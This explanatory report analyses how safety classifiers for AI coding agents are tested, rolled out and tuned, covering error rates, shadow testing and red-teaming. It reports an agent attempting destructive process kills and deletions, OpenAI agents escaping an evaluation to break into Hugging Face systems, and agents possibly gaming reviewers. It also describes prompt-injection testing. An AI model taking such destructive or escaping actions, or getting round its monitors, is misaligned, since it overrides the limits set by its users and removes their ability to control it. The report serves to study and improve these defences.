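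With one model, Jev 1.14, the clearer policy raised recall from 89.3% to 98.2%. It also reduced false positives from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, or from about 77 to 12. Recall rose on all 23 models available for the comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and false positives fell on 21 of them.

Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field. The gain might be smaller on real actions that resemble the examples less closely, though a follow-up with 16 scenarios written after the first studies gives some reassurance, since recall improved there too, on 22 of the 23 models. A model's published error rate therefore depends on the policy it was tested with, and a company that writes its own rules shouldn't expect to reproduce it.

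### What OpenAI's recall figures count

Trębacz and colleagues published several recall figures for Codex's automatic reviewer in April 2026. They don't give the number of cases behind any figure, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

| Test | What counts as a success | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | The reviewer denies a case of unintended data transfer, weakened security or irreversible change | 90.3% | 9.7% |
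| Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | The reviewer denies remote code execution, theft of secrets or an upload to an outside party | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | As above, with destructive deletion and data tampering among the additional categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Hard cases from a benchmark called MonitoringBench | The reviewer would reject at least one action in the whole record of a run | 96.1% | 3.9% |

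The 99.3% appears in the main results and the 90.2% in a footnote. Including attack categories beyond the three main ones raises the miss rate 14-fold, from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, part of the increase reflects a disagreement about labels. If the researchers agreed with half of the allowed cases and relabelled those as harmless, the miss rate would be about 5%, still several times the original 0.7%.

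A recall of 96.1% is easier to achieve on whole runs than on individual actions. If a run contains three harmful actions and the reviewer catches each with a probability of 66%, independently of the others, it catches at least one of them 96% of the time. It might catch only the third, after the first two have done damage. Wrongly rejecting a harmless action in a harmful run also counts as a success. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless actions has an 18% chance of rejecting at least one in a run with 20 of them.

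OpenAI measured Codex's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions using generated cases, while Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% using real ones, so the two figures don't show which classifier is better. Auto mode's miss rate was about a third as high on synthetic data leaks as on real overeager actions, which suggests that using real or invented cases could easily affect the miss rate more than the choice of product. Anthropic also reports a 7% miss rate on attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety company, and warns against treating that figure as the rate on real traffic.

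The choice of denominator affects the approval rate too. The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are 1% of the 720 actions that went to the reviewer but 0.07% of all 10,000. Trębacz and colleagues publish both an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those that never left the sandbox, and the 99.1% for requests that users had approved. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 real calls included exempt ones. If half were exempt, the published false-positive rate of 0.4% would be 0.8% of the calls that the classifier judged.

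Prompt injection rates also depend on whether they count individual attempts or targets that an attacker eventually gets through to. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time when the attacker was allowed 15. For Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. Sol was therefore ten times as vulnerable over 15 attempts, but comparing its single-attempt rate with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would make the two models look close. These figures measure how well the agent's own model resists attacks, before any classifier is involved.

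### A test that left the classifier little to do

Trajectory Labs ran its prompt-injection test for Anthropic in July 2026, using scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without approval checks | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review |
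|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is very weak evidence about auto mode's classifier. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts with the checks off, the 0.09% success rate amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The classifier therefore had almost nothing to stop. Even if auto mode had no effect, another 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about 14% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

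The Codex result is more informative because it compares two modes. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 42 in Auto-review mode, a reduction of 69%. But Full Access mode removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the reduction combines the effects of both, and Anthropic's article doesn't separate them. Similarly, turning on auto mode adds both a tool-result scanner and the action classifier.

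With the sandbox and reviewer, 31% as many attacks succeeded as without them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 99.3% recall on prompt injections, because the attacks were different and an attack can succeed without the agent ever making a request that goes to the reviewer. Success rates also differed between tasks with text results and tasks in which the agent operated a browser from screenshots, and the OpenAI models did worse on the browser tasks. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection for both products, so the test excluded any safeguards built into the companies' own browser extensions.

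The comparison between the two products has further limits. Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that is not among those reported. If anything, such attacks should transfer better to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes Claude's low rates more impressive. But Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared. Most of the gap between 0% and 5.83% could come from the underlying models, whose rates already differed by a factor of about 200 with the checks off.

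A result of zero on a fixed set of attacks also doesn't cover other attacks. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks on a different model, whereas a real attacker can experiment on the current product and keep whatever works. According to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode in August 2026 that he claims works 80% of the time.

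### Comparing the tests

Developers rarely publish results from the same test. VentureBeat compared four companies' prompt-injection disclosures. It found that Anthropic's tests included an outside benchmark and an internal browser test with 129 environments, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to other services. Ranking two classifiers reliably requires running both on the same actions, with the same labels and the same rule for counting exempt actions.

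The table lists the main published results. Vendors ran or paid for most of the tests, and they chose the workloads as well.

| Test | Workload | Unit counted | Source of labels | Who paid for or ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | Action | Employees' refusals and later flags, then curation | Anthropic | 17% missed |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode, April 2026 | 128 ambiguous operations requests | Action that changes something | Fixed answer key, applied by Claude Opus | Independent researchers | 81.0% missed; 70.3% of those reviewed |
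| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | Case | Not described | OpenAI | 9.7% missed |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | Case | Not described | OpenAI | 0.7% missed in three categories; 9.8% in all |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex, April 2026 | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | Whole run | Not described | OpenAI | 3.9% missed |
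| Trajectory Labs, both products, July 2026 | 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten runs each | Attack attempt | Whether the attack succeeded | Anthropic | 0% succeeded with auto mode; 5.83% with Auto-review |
| Wu and colleagues, auto mode with a substitute model, October 2026 | 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool | Task | Harm built into each task | University researchers | 62.7% ended in harm |
| Beno, Jev 1.14, 2026 | Synthetic tool calls | Tool call | Blind labelling against 28 rules | Agent Approve, a vendor | 10.7% missed; 1.8% with a clearer policy |

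## How is a classifier introduced before anyone relies on it?

A classifier's error rates depend heavily on the workload, so a team has to measure them on its own agents' actions instead of relying on somebody else's test. It can do this before the verdicts have any effect, by running the classifier on real work and recording what it would have decided while people continue to make the decisions. Engineers call this silent classification, or shadow mode.

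Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a gradual introduction in detail. Vercel is a web hosting company that sells the agent it describes there. Its classifier judges pull requests in the repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. Developers submit more than 400 pull requests a week to this repository, and a person used to have to approve every one. Pull requests waited an average of 29 hours to be merged, although over half of the approvals came without comments.

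### Vercel's three phases

The classifier is a Gemini model that reads the edits, title and description of each pull request and labels it HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers changes such as styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the edits before it gives a label, which is meant to tie the label to the code rather than the title. If it finds no evidence of risk, the label is LOW. That default could make it miss edits that look harmless but break code it doesn't receive.

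In the first phase, Vercel's classifier labelled every pull request, but people still approved every one. The label appeared only as an informational entry among the automatic checks. Engineers compared the labels with their own assessments and revised the prompt for about three weeks, until the classifier met their accuracy thresholds. Vercel doesn't publish those thresholds. It reports that the classifier labels 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes HIGH, compared with 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes, so about one security change in twelve gets a LOW label.

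In the second phase, Vercel's agent posted the label and its reasons as a comment on each pull request. Engineers could dispute the reasoning and click a link marked "Incorrect?" to report a mistake. In the third phase, the agent began approving LOW changes itself, though engineers could still ask for a review of their own LOW changes. HIGH changes received a warning and still needed a person's approval.

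Some decisions never depended on the model. Any change to 100 or more files counts as HIGH. Designated owners must approve every change to certain folders, whatever its label. First-time contributors and placeholder accounts never get automatic approval, and if the model fails or returns invalid output, a person reviews the change. Some of the mislabelled security changes would therefore still have reached a reviewer, but Vercel doesn't report how many.

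Before the test, Vercel chose three conditions that would end it:

- The revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undoes, rises above 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%.
- Rollbacks, in which the live site returns to an earlier version, exceed 7.2 a week, described as three times their usual number.
- The team's sentiment turns negative.

Choosing limits in advance is useful because a team that has got used to faster merging may find an excuse for each failure. But Vercel's limits were loose. If half of all changes skipped review and the revert rate for the rest stayed the same, the rate among the unreviewed changes would have to rise by almost 7 percentage points before the overall rate reached 5.1%. If the limit applied only to unreviewed changes, 34 of 671 could have been reverted without ending the test. The third condition had no number. The rollback limit also implies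 a usual rate of 2.4 rollbacks a week, while the results give 2.8, and Vercel doesn't explain the difference.

### What 671 unreviewed merges can show

After automatic approval began, 671 LOW changes merged without review, and Vercel reverted none of them. The 95% upper bound on their revert rate is 0.6%, using the Wilson formula. Another 513 LOW changes were reviewed, and Vercel reverted two of them (0.39%). Vercel concludes that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

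That is accurate, but the test could only have detected a large difference. If the unreviewed changes had the same true revert rate of 0.39%, there was still a 7% chance that none of the 671 would be reverted. The reviewed group's rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 1.4%. The true rate for unreviewed changes is probably below 1%, because a rate that high would almost certainly have produced at least one revert. But the test doesn't rule out that skipping review doubles a very low rate.

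Vercel calls the reviewed LOW changes a control group, but authors chose whether to ask for a review. Authors who feel unsure about a change have a good reason to ask, so the unreviewed changes were probably safer from the start. That would make skipping review look better than it is. Assigning LOW changes to the two groups at random would remove this bias, but Vercel would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.4% to 0.8%. At 400 pull requests a week, that would take more than six months.

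The revert count also includes only harm that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Engineers often repair a fault with a further edit instead. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and the 1,184 LOW changes represent only a few weeks of work in this repository. Fewer people had read the unreviewed changes, so fewer could have noticed a problem in them.

Reviewers' objections would be a more sensitive measure than reverts. Vercel reports that reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of LOW pull requests. If they would have objected equally often to the 671 that skipped review, about six of those merged with something a reviewer would have wanted fixed, or about 14 if Vercel's percentage includes LOW changes that nobody reviewed. These problems may have been minor, but skipping review let them through, and the revert rate doesn't include them.

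Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. Only one involved an incident, caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled that change HIGH, but a person reviewed, approved and merged it. Vercel presents this as a danger that the classifier caught and the human let through. The label was right, but a HIGH label marks a type of change and doesn't necessarily identify the fault. Here it only sent the change to a person for approval, which the old rules also required.

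The 58% in the title also doesn't match this dataset. The 671 unreviewed changes are 57% of the LOW ones, and every HIGH change needs a review, so fewer than 57% of all changes skipped review. The 58% must come from another period or another way of counting.

Framer, which makes a website builder, skipped the silent phase, according to the developer blog kurtextrem. It turned on automatic approval for a month, monitored the approved pull requests closely and then checked the results. The team found no approved pull request that a person would have firmly rejected. Reading approved changes can reveal problems that never lead to a revert, which Vercel's measure would miss. But any harm would have happened before the check, and "firmly rejected" is a low standard.

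### What silent classification can and can't measure

Silent classification shows how often the classifier's labels match people's, how much work those labels would create, and what the classifier costs to run. If it labels 30% of 400 weekly pull requests HIGH, 120 a week would need a reviewer. Vercel pays about 5.4 cents per assessment and $51 a week, so it runs roughly 940 assessments a week, or more than two per pull request. Presumably the classifier assesses a change again when its author edits it.

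The silent phase is also the best time to look for misses, because people still review everything. If a reviewer rejects a change that the classifier labelled LOW, the team has found a possible miss without anyone being harmed. Once LOW changes skip review, the team loses most of that evidence.

Three weeks won't produce many such cases, though. At Vercel's usual rates, about 1,200 pull requests would lead to only about 20 reverts, including reverts of HIGH changes. Vercel was also revising the prompt throughout, so the final version may have run on only some of the 1,200. A team can partly solve this by saving the inputs and running each new version on all of them. OpenAI did something similar when it ran the Codex reviewer on requests from March that users had already approved.

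Agreement between reviewers and the classifier is easiest to interpret when reviewers can't see the label. A reviewer who sees LOW may read less carefully and approve a change that deserved a closer look, which then counts as agreement. Vercel's first phase did not fully avoid this problem, because the label was visible among the checks. The second phase put it in a comment on every pull request. Disputed labels from that phase are useful, but the fact that nobody disputed a label is weak evidence that it was right.

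Silent classification can't show how an agent will respond to a block. If the classifier flags a force-push during a silent test, the push can still go ahead, and the agent continues from there. With blocking turned on, the agent might ask the user, find a safer method or try the same thing with a different command. Retries can also trigger further blocks, so the silent log doesn't show how often an agent would reach Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex recovers from more than half of its denials, which they could measure only because the denials were real. OpenAI also monitors whether the agent tries to game the reviewer, which an agent has no reason to do when the verdicts have no effect.

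People change their behaviour too. After automatic approval began at Vercel, the busiest time for merging moved from 2–4 pm to 6–10 pm, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. The average author went from 2.6 pull requests a week to 3.8. More code therefore reached the live site when fewer colleagues were likely to be online, a risk that the silent data couldn't have shown. Vercel doesn't compare revert rates by time of day.

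Authors could also learn to split a large change into parts of fewer than 100 files, or to describe it so that it's more likely to get a LOW label. Vercel doesn't report whether anyone did. Attackers have a stronger incentive to wait until the classifier can approve changes, since they gain little by fooling it before then. Vercel tests three kinds of prompt injection whenever it deploys the classifier and requires it to resist all three. Those tests can catch a known weakness that has returned, but they can't show how often a new attack would work. An attack could get a dangerous change labeled LOW, which is worse than the outcome Vercel describes as the worst, automatic approval of one low-risk change.

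Vercel has made the system permanent in this repository and is repeating the three phases in others. Meta, by comparison, keeps a separate track record for each source of code changes.

### How the agent products became defaults

The developers of the three coding agents instead used their classifiers internally, then released them as options, and in two cases made them the default. None of their accounts includes a stopping rule like Vercel's.

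| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence published around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Claude Code auto mode, preview on the Team plan | False blocks on 10,000 real actions; misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic leaks |
| 23 April | Codex Auto-review, optional | A week later: approval rates on internal traffic and recall on synthetic cases |
| 29 May | Cursor Auto-review, optional | Test method, overall block rate and share of chats interrupted |
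| By 11 June | Cursor Auto-review, default for new users | The same |
| 10 July | Claude Code auto mode, generally available | No new error rates in the announcement |
| 14 August | Claude Code auto mode, default on Pro, Max and Team plans | Comparison with human testers, tests with attacks, analysis of flagged sessions |
| Around October | Claude Code auto mode, default on every plan and provider for terminal and VS Code sessions | No new measurements in the documentation |

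#### Claude Code

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote in August that his team had used auto mode exclusively "for many months", according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. The first outside users got auto mode through a March preview that an administrator had to enable, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

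On launch day, Willison wrote that he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits much more than a model whose answers can vary. He also pointed out that the default rules allowed an agent to install a project's listed packages. If the list doesn't fix exact versions, the agent could install a version that an attacker has just compromised. A package called LiteLLM had been compromised that very morning. More silent testing wouldn't necessarily have exposed this gap, because the classifier would have been following its policy correctly.

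Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan in May and to three outside cloud platforms in June, according to its release notes *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* and *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*. Users on those platforms at first had to set an extra option. Anthropic made the mode generally available on 10 July.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the change on the day it took effect. Users who had set their own default kept it. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and API users for the time being, so that administrators could review the change.

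Anthropic published much more evidence for this step than for the preview, including a study in which 1,053 paid testers faced a dangerous command. It also described three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. These cases show that the classifier can prevent serious damage, but they don't measure how often it fails.

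The August article doesn't update the 17% miss rate on overeager actions or the 0.4% false-positive rate, although both came from an earlier version of the classifier. It also doesn't discuss the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues had reported in April. New measurements would have been valuable because making auto mode the default brings in a different group of users. Preview users had chosen auto mode and presumably knew something about its limits, whereas many of the new users hadn't chosen it, and fewer of them are likely to have told the classifier which servers belong to their company.

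Anthropic's advice also changed. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but it doesn't repeat the advice to use an isolated environment. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The article's data covers only Claude Code, so it doesn't directly measure how the classifier performs in the other apps.

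As of late November, Anthropic's documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode from version 2.1.283 onward for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Soldani checked version 2.1.246 on 26 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). If releases came at a steady pace between those dates, version 2.1.283 appeared in early October.

Organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, and so do unattended runs unless somebody selects another mode. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organization. Anthropic can also turn it off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start in manual mode. Anthropic can therefore turn off auto mode quickly if something goes wrong, but the documentation doesn't specify what would lead it to do so.

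#### Codex

According to *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (Vaughan, 2026), the Codex reviewer began as an experimental feature that was off by default. OpenAI tested it for usability and safety before using it internally, then released it on 23 April. By 30 April, when Trębacz and colleagues published the results, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app. This usage is good evidence that the reviewer didn't disrupt their work, but weaker evidence that it was safe.

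Auto-review was still off by default in August, when OpenAI added a command-line option for Codex users to turn it on (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

#### Cursor

Cursor moved fastest, and by 11 June, less than two weeks after the release, Gomes and McPeak were describing Auto-review as the default for new users. They reported that the classifier blocked about 4% of the actions it judged and that about 7% of chats in this mode had at least one interruption. Some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

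These figures measure how much the classifier interrupts people. The blocks behind a 4% block rate could be almost all correct or almost all false, and Cursor published neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate.

Existing users could switch to Auto-review without meaning to. When the agent asked to run a command, the approval card included a box marked "Enable Auto-review", ticked by default. Clicking "Run" without unticking it approved the command and also changed the mode for later ones. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, one user thought the setting kept reverting by itself. In *Run mode not respected*, another user, Paul_Boudreaux, complained that the box overrode his security settings without consent, and Cursor replied that it was "an intentional nudge". The number of people using Auto-review is therefore a poor measure of how many decided to rely on it.

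## How do errors found in use improve the classifier?

Using a classifier for real decisions produces evidence about its errors that no test set contains. But most of this evidence concerns false blocks, so a team that simply responds to it will tend to make the classifier too permissive.

### Signals from a running classifier

For Codex's automatic reviewer, OpenAI tracks how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects those requests, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as monitoring friction. OpenAI separately has people and AI systems attack the reviewer to find what it misses. A team can also count interrupted sessions, collect disputes (as Vercel does through the link in its comments), and read incident reports.

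| Signal | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | A sudden change in the classifier, the agent or the work | Barely responds to misses |
| Most-blocked commands | A missing trust setting or an unclear rule | Covers only blocked actions |
| User overrides | Likely false blocks | Users sometimes override correct blocks |
| Disputed labels | Reasoning that looks wrong to someone who knows the code | Most people who disagree won't bother to report it |
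| Sessions interrupted | How often blocks take up a person's time | Leaves out blocks that the agent got around, safely or not |
| Incident reports | Misses that did visible damage | Leaves out misses that nobody noticed |

An agent often finds another way forward after a block, so the block rate can differ widely from the interruption rate. In Cursor's early figures, the classifier blocked about 4% of the actions it judged, and about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. These percentages don't show how well the agent recovers from blocks, because Gomes and McPeak don't publish the number of judged actions per chat. If a typical chat had ten judged actions and the blocks were independent, about a third of chats would contain a block, and fewer than one block in five would have interrupted anyone. With only two judged actions per chat, nearly nine in ten blocks would have. Gomes and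 McPeak also compare the 7% with the roughly 40% of actions that some enterprise customers previously had blocked, but a share of chats isn't directly comparable to a share of actions.

A stable block rate is poor evidence that a classifier still works. The rate depends on both kinds of verdict:

block rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a team's agents propose 10,000 classified actions a week, 10 of them harmful, and the classifier has auto mode's published error rates. It would stop about 48 actions a week, 40 of them harmless. If a faulty update halved its recall, the classifier would still stop about 44. A weekly count of 48 can easily vary by a dozen by chance, so the team probably wouldn't notice that missed harmful actions had risen from about two a week to about six.

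Overrides provide more information about individual blocks. When OpenAI's monitoring of long-running agents pauses a session, the user can review the case and decide whether the agent should continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Each decision to continue may indicate a false block. But the user may also be giving permission that didn't exist when the monitor paused the session, so someone still has to read the case before using it to tune the system.

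### Why complaints loosen a classifier

When a classifier blocks a harmless action, the user often knows it was harmless and complains about the lost time. A missed harmful action looks like ordinary finished work until somebody finds the damage. Correct blocks are also hard to recognize, because nobody learns what the blocked action would have done. If the classifier stops an agent from deleting a folder that looks temporary, the user may never find out whether the folder held the only copy of a file, and may report the block as a mistake.

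In the example above, the classifier makes about 40 false blocks, 8 correct blocks and 2 misses a week. Suppose users complain about half of the false blocks and a quarter of the correct ones, and somebody traces the damage from one miss in four. The team then receives 22 complaints about blocks a week and one report of a miss every two weeks, or 44 complaints for each reported miss. But if a false block wastes 1 minute and a miss wastes 1,000 minutes, the misses account for 98% of the lost time.

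A team that works through those complaints will probably add exceptions, such as allowing deletions in any folder with "temp" in its name. That exception might remove ten false blocks a week but let through one more harmful deletion. Avoiding the blocks saves 10 minutes, while the deletion wastes 1,000. Yet the block rate falls, users override fewer verdicts and fewer sessions stop, so the change looks successful by every measure except incident reports, which may take months to arrive. A few more such exceptions would make the classifier much less safe than the version the team tested.

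People underreport harm even inside an AI company. For five months, OpenAI ran a separate monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions, checking them after the agents had acted. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as incidents they had not. The unreported incidents are better evidence of the monitor's value, because a team relying on reports alone would have missed them, and the problems that employees notice may also be the easiest for a monitor to detect.

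### Looking for the misses

The most direct remedy is to read a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed. This can reveal kinds of harm that nobody has written a rule for, but it is inefficient when misses are rare. With about 2 harmful actions among 9,950 allowed ones, someone who read 1,000 would have more than an 80% chance of finding none. Finding none would show only that the rate of harmful actions among those allowed is below about 0.3%, which is 15 times the true rate. A random audit is better at catching a large failure. If a new exception made one in a hundred allowed actions harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten harmful actions.

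Auditors find more misses per hour if they concentrate on suspicious actions. A slower, stronger model can score the allowed actions afterward, and people can read the ones with the highest scores. A two-stage classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode allows sorting with less compute, because auditors can start with the actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage released. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the second stage would release about 810 flagged actions, one of them harmful. Misses would be about 18 times as common in that group as among the actions that the first stage passes by itself, though this estimate rests on Anthropic's 52 real examples.

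Anthropic did something similar with whole sessions. It had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second rating is necessary because a user may order a destructive deletion, and the classifier has not made an error if the agent then carries it out.

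A sample that favors suspicious actions can't be treated as random. Suppose a team has 100,000 allowed actions, and a grading model marks 1,000 of them as suspicious. The team reads 500 of the suspicious actions and finds 10 harmful ones, which suggests about 20 among the 1,000. It also reads 500 of the other 99,000 and finds none. The best estimate is 20 misses in total, but finding none in 500 is also compatible with almost 600 more among the 99,000. Reading the suspicious actions turns up errors to fix, while almost all the uncertainty about the overall miss rate comes from the other actions.

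Planted cases avoid the shortage of harmful actions. A team takes a recording of a real session, inserts a harmful step, and checks whether the classifier would stop it, without running the step. If the team did this with 50 cases a week, the faulty update in the earlier example would cut the number caught from about 42 to about 21, a drop too large to be put down to chance. But like other invented cases, planted cases cover only harms somebody has thought of.

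Alerts from deliberate internal attacks need a tag so that nobody counts them as real incidents. SecurityBrief's account of OpenAI's monitor mentions about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from such attacks. A reader who didn't separate those out could badly overestimate how often the agents misbehaved.

### Turning incidents into tests

Real incidents can reveal harms that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some employees began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. It found, for example, that the model remembered its instructions less reliably as a session went on, which a test made of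 short tasks would have been unlikely to expose.

OpenAI found that improving on these tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. That supports the method, but OpenAI also changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

Developers can also use an incident to test existing safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later tested its production safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. Such a test can show that a safeguard would have stopped a step the agents took, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened next, because agents that persistent would probably have looked for another way in.

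### Two weeks with Apollo Research

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research on auto mode is the best-documented case of finding errors, fixing them and checking the fix. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo's three datasets covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, along with recommendations for each weak area.

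Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists four problems that the exercise raised for anyone building such a classifier. Two of them, deciding what counts as a user's authorization and which destinations are safe for data, had already come up in earlier tests of auto mode. A third is deciding when to block a risky change. For example, an agent might add a line to a deployment script that would make a private storage folder public. A classifier that blocks the edit will also block many harmless drafts, but one that waits until the script runs has only one chance to catch the problem. Auto mode mostly waits until then, because edits inside the project folder skip review.

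The fourth problem is how much context to give the classifier. More context helps it judge an action, but it also increases cost, delay and the openings for prompt injection. Models also tend to do worse with very long inputs. Anthropic's main fix was to add a few specific pieces of information: whether a repository is public, whether a folder has uncommitted work, and rules for handling different kinds of data.

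Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

For 100 attacks, a 12% miss rate means 12 missed and 88 caught. The new version catches half of the 12 but misses 2% of the 88, so it misses about eight in total. That is close to the published 7%, and the difference could come from rounding or a larger improvement on the shared attacks. A team that retested only the 12 old misses would report six fixed and none broken. To avoid this, a team can keep every case the classifier has ever caught and rerun them all after each change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes doing this for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by retesting GPT-6 Astra on those found in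 earlier rounds.

The improvement would mean much less without the held-out set, because Anthropic had seen the shared attacks and could have blocked each one with a narrow rule that did nothing against others. It hadn't seen the held-out attacks, so the gain there must come from something more general. But the same company devised both sets over the same two weeks, so the result shows that the fix works on new attacks of a similar kind, not how the classifier would fare against a different attacker. The held-out set can also check only one round of changes, because once Anthropic learns from those failures and adjusts the classifier again, it needs new attacks to check the adjustment.

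Anthropic didn't publish how many attacks there were, so readers can't tell how precise "about half" is. If the classifier had originally missed 12 held-out attacks and caught six of them after the fix, the 95% interval would run from 25% to 75%. Anthropic also didn't publish the false-positive rate before and after the fix. A classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more actions of every kind, and only a retest on harmless actions would rule that out.

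The 7% figure is also not the miss rate on real traffic, as Anthropic warns. Apollo designed the attacks to find where the classifier fails, and they are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The classifier still may not do better in ordinary use, because obvious malice can be easier to recognize than a well-meant action that goes slightly too far. In Anthropic's own test, auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions.

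### When a tested classifier goes stale

A test result applies to one combination of agent, classifier model, tools and policy, and it can go out of date when any of these is replaced. A new policy makes some of the old labels wrong, so the team has to relabel its test cases before retesting. A new tool brings actions that none of the old cases resemble. If an agent that has only edited code gains access to the company's payment system, the classifier's low miss rate on shell commands is little evidence that it will catch harmful refunds.

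Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk pull requests, although a person still merges them. Stark (2026) explains in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that a senior executive must explicitly approve any change to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the reviewer's prompt. Ona also treats a switch to a different AI model as a material policy change, because a new model may interpret the same policy differently and apply a stricter or looser threshold.

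Stark also writes that the system would still work with a different model. That is plausible for Ona's measurable criteria, such as fewer than 1,000 changed lines and no database migrations, which almost any model could check. It is less plausible for the reviewer's other job, flagging anything else a person should look at, because that depends on the model's judgment. An executive's approval doesn't test that judgment, but running the new model on past pull requests would.

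A new agent model is easier to overlook because the classifier itself hasn't changed, but the agent determines how many harmful actions the classifier receives and of what kind. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If harmful proposals also halved, from 10 to 5 per 10,000 actions, a classifier with auto mode's error rates would still make 40 false blocks but only about 4 correct ones, so the share of correct blocks would fall from 17% to 9%. Users would find the classifier more annoying, although only the agent had changed, and their complaints would add to the pressure to loosen it.

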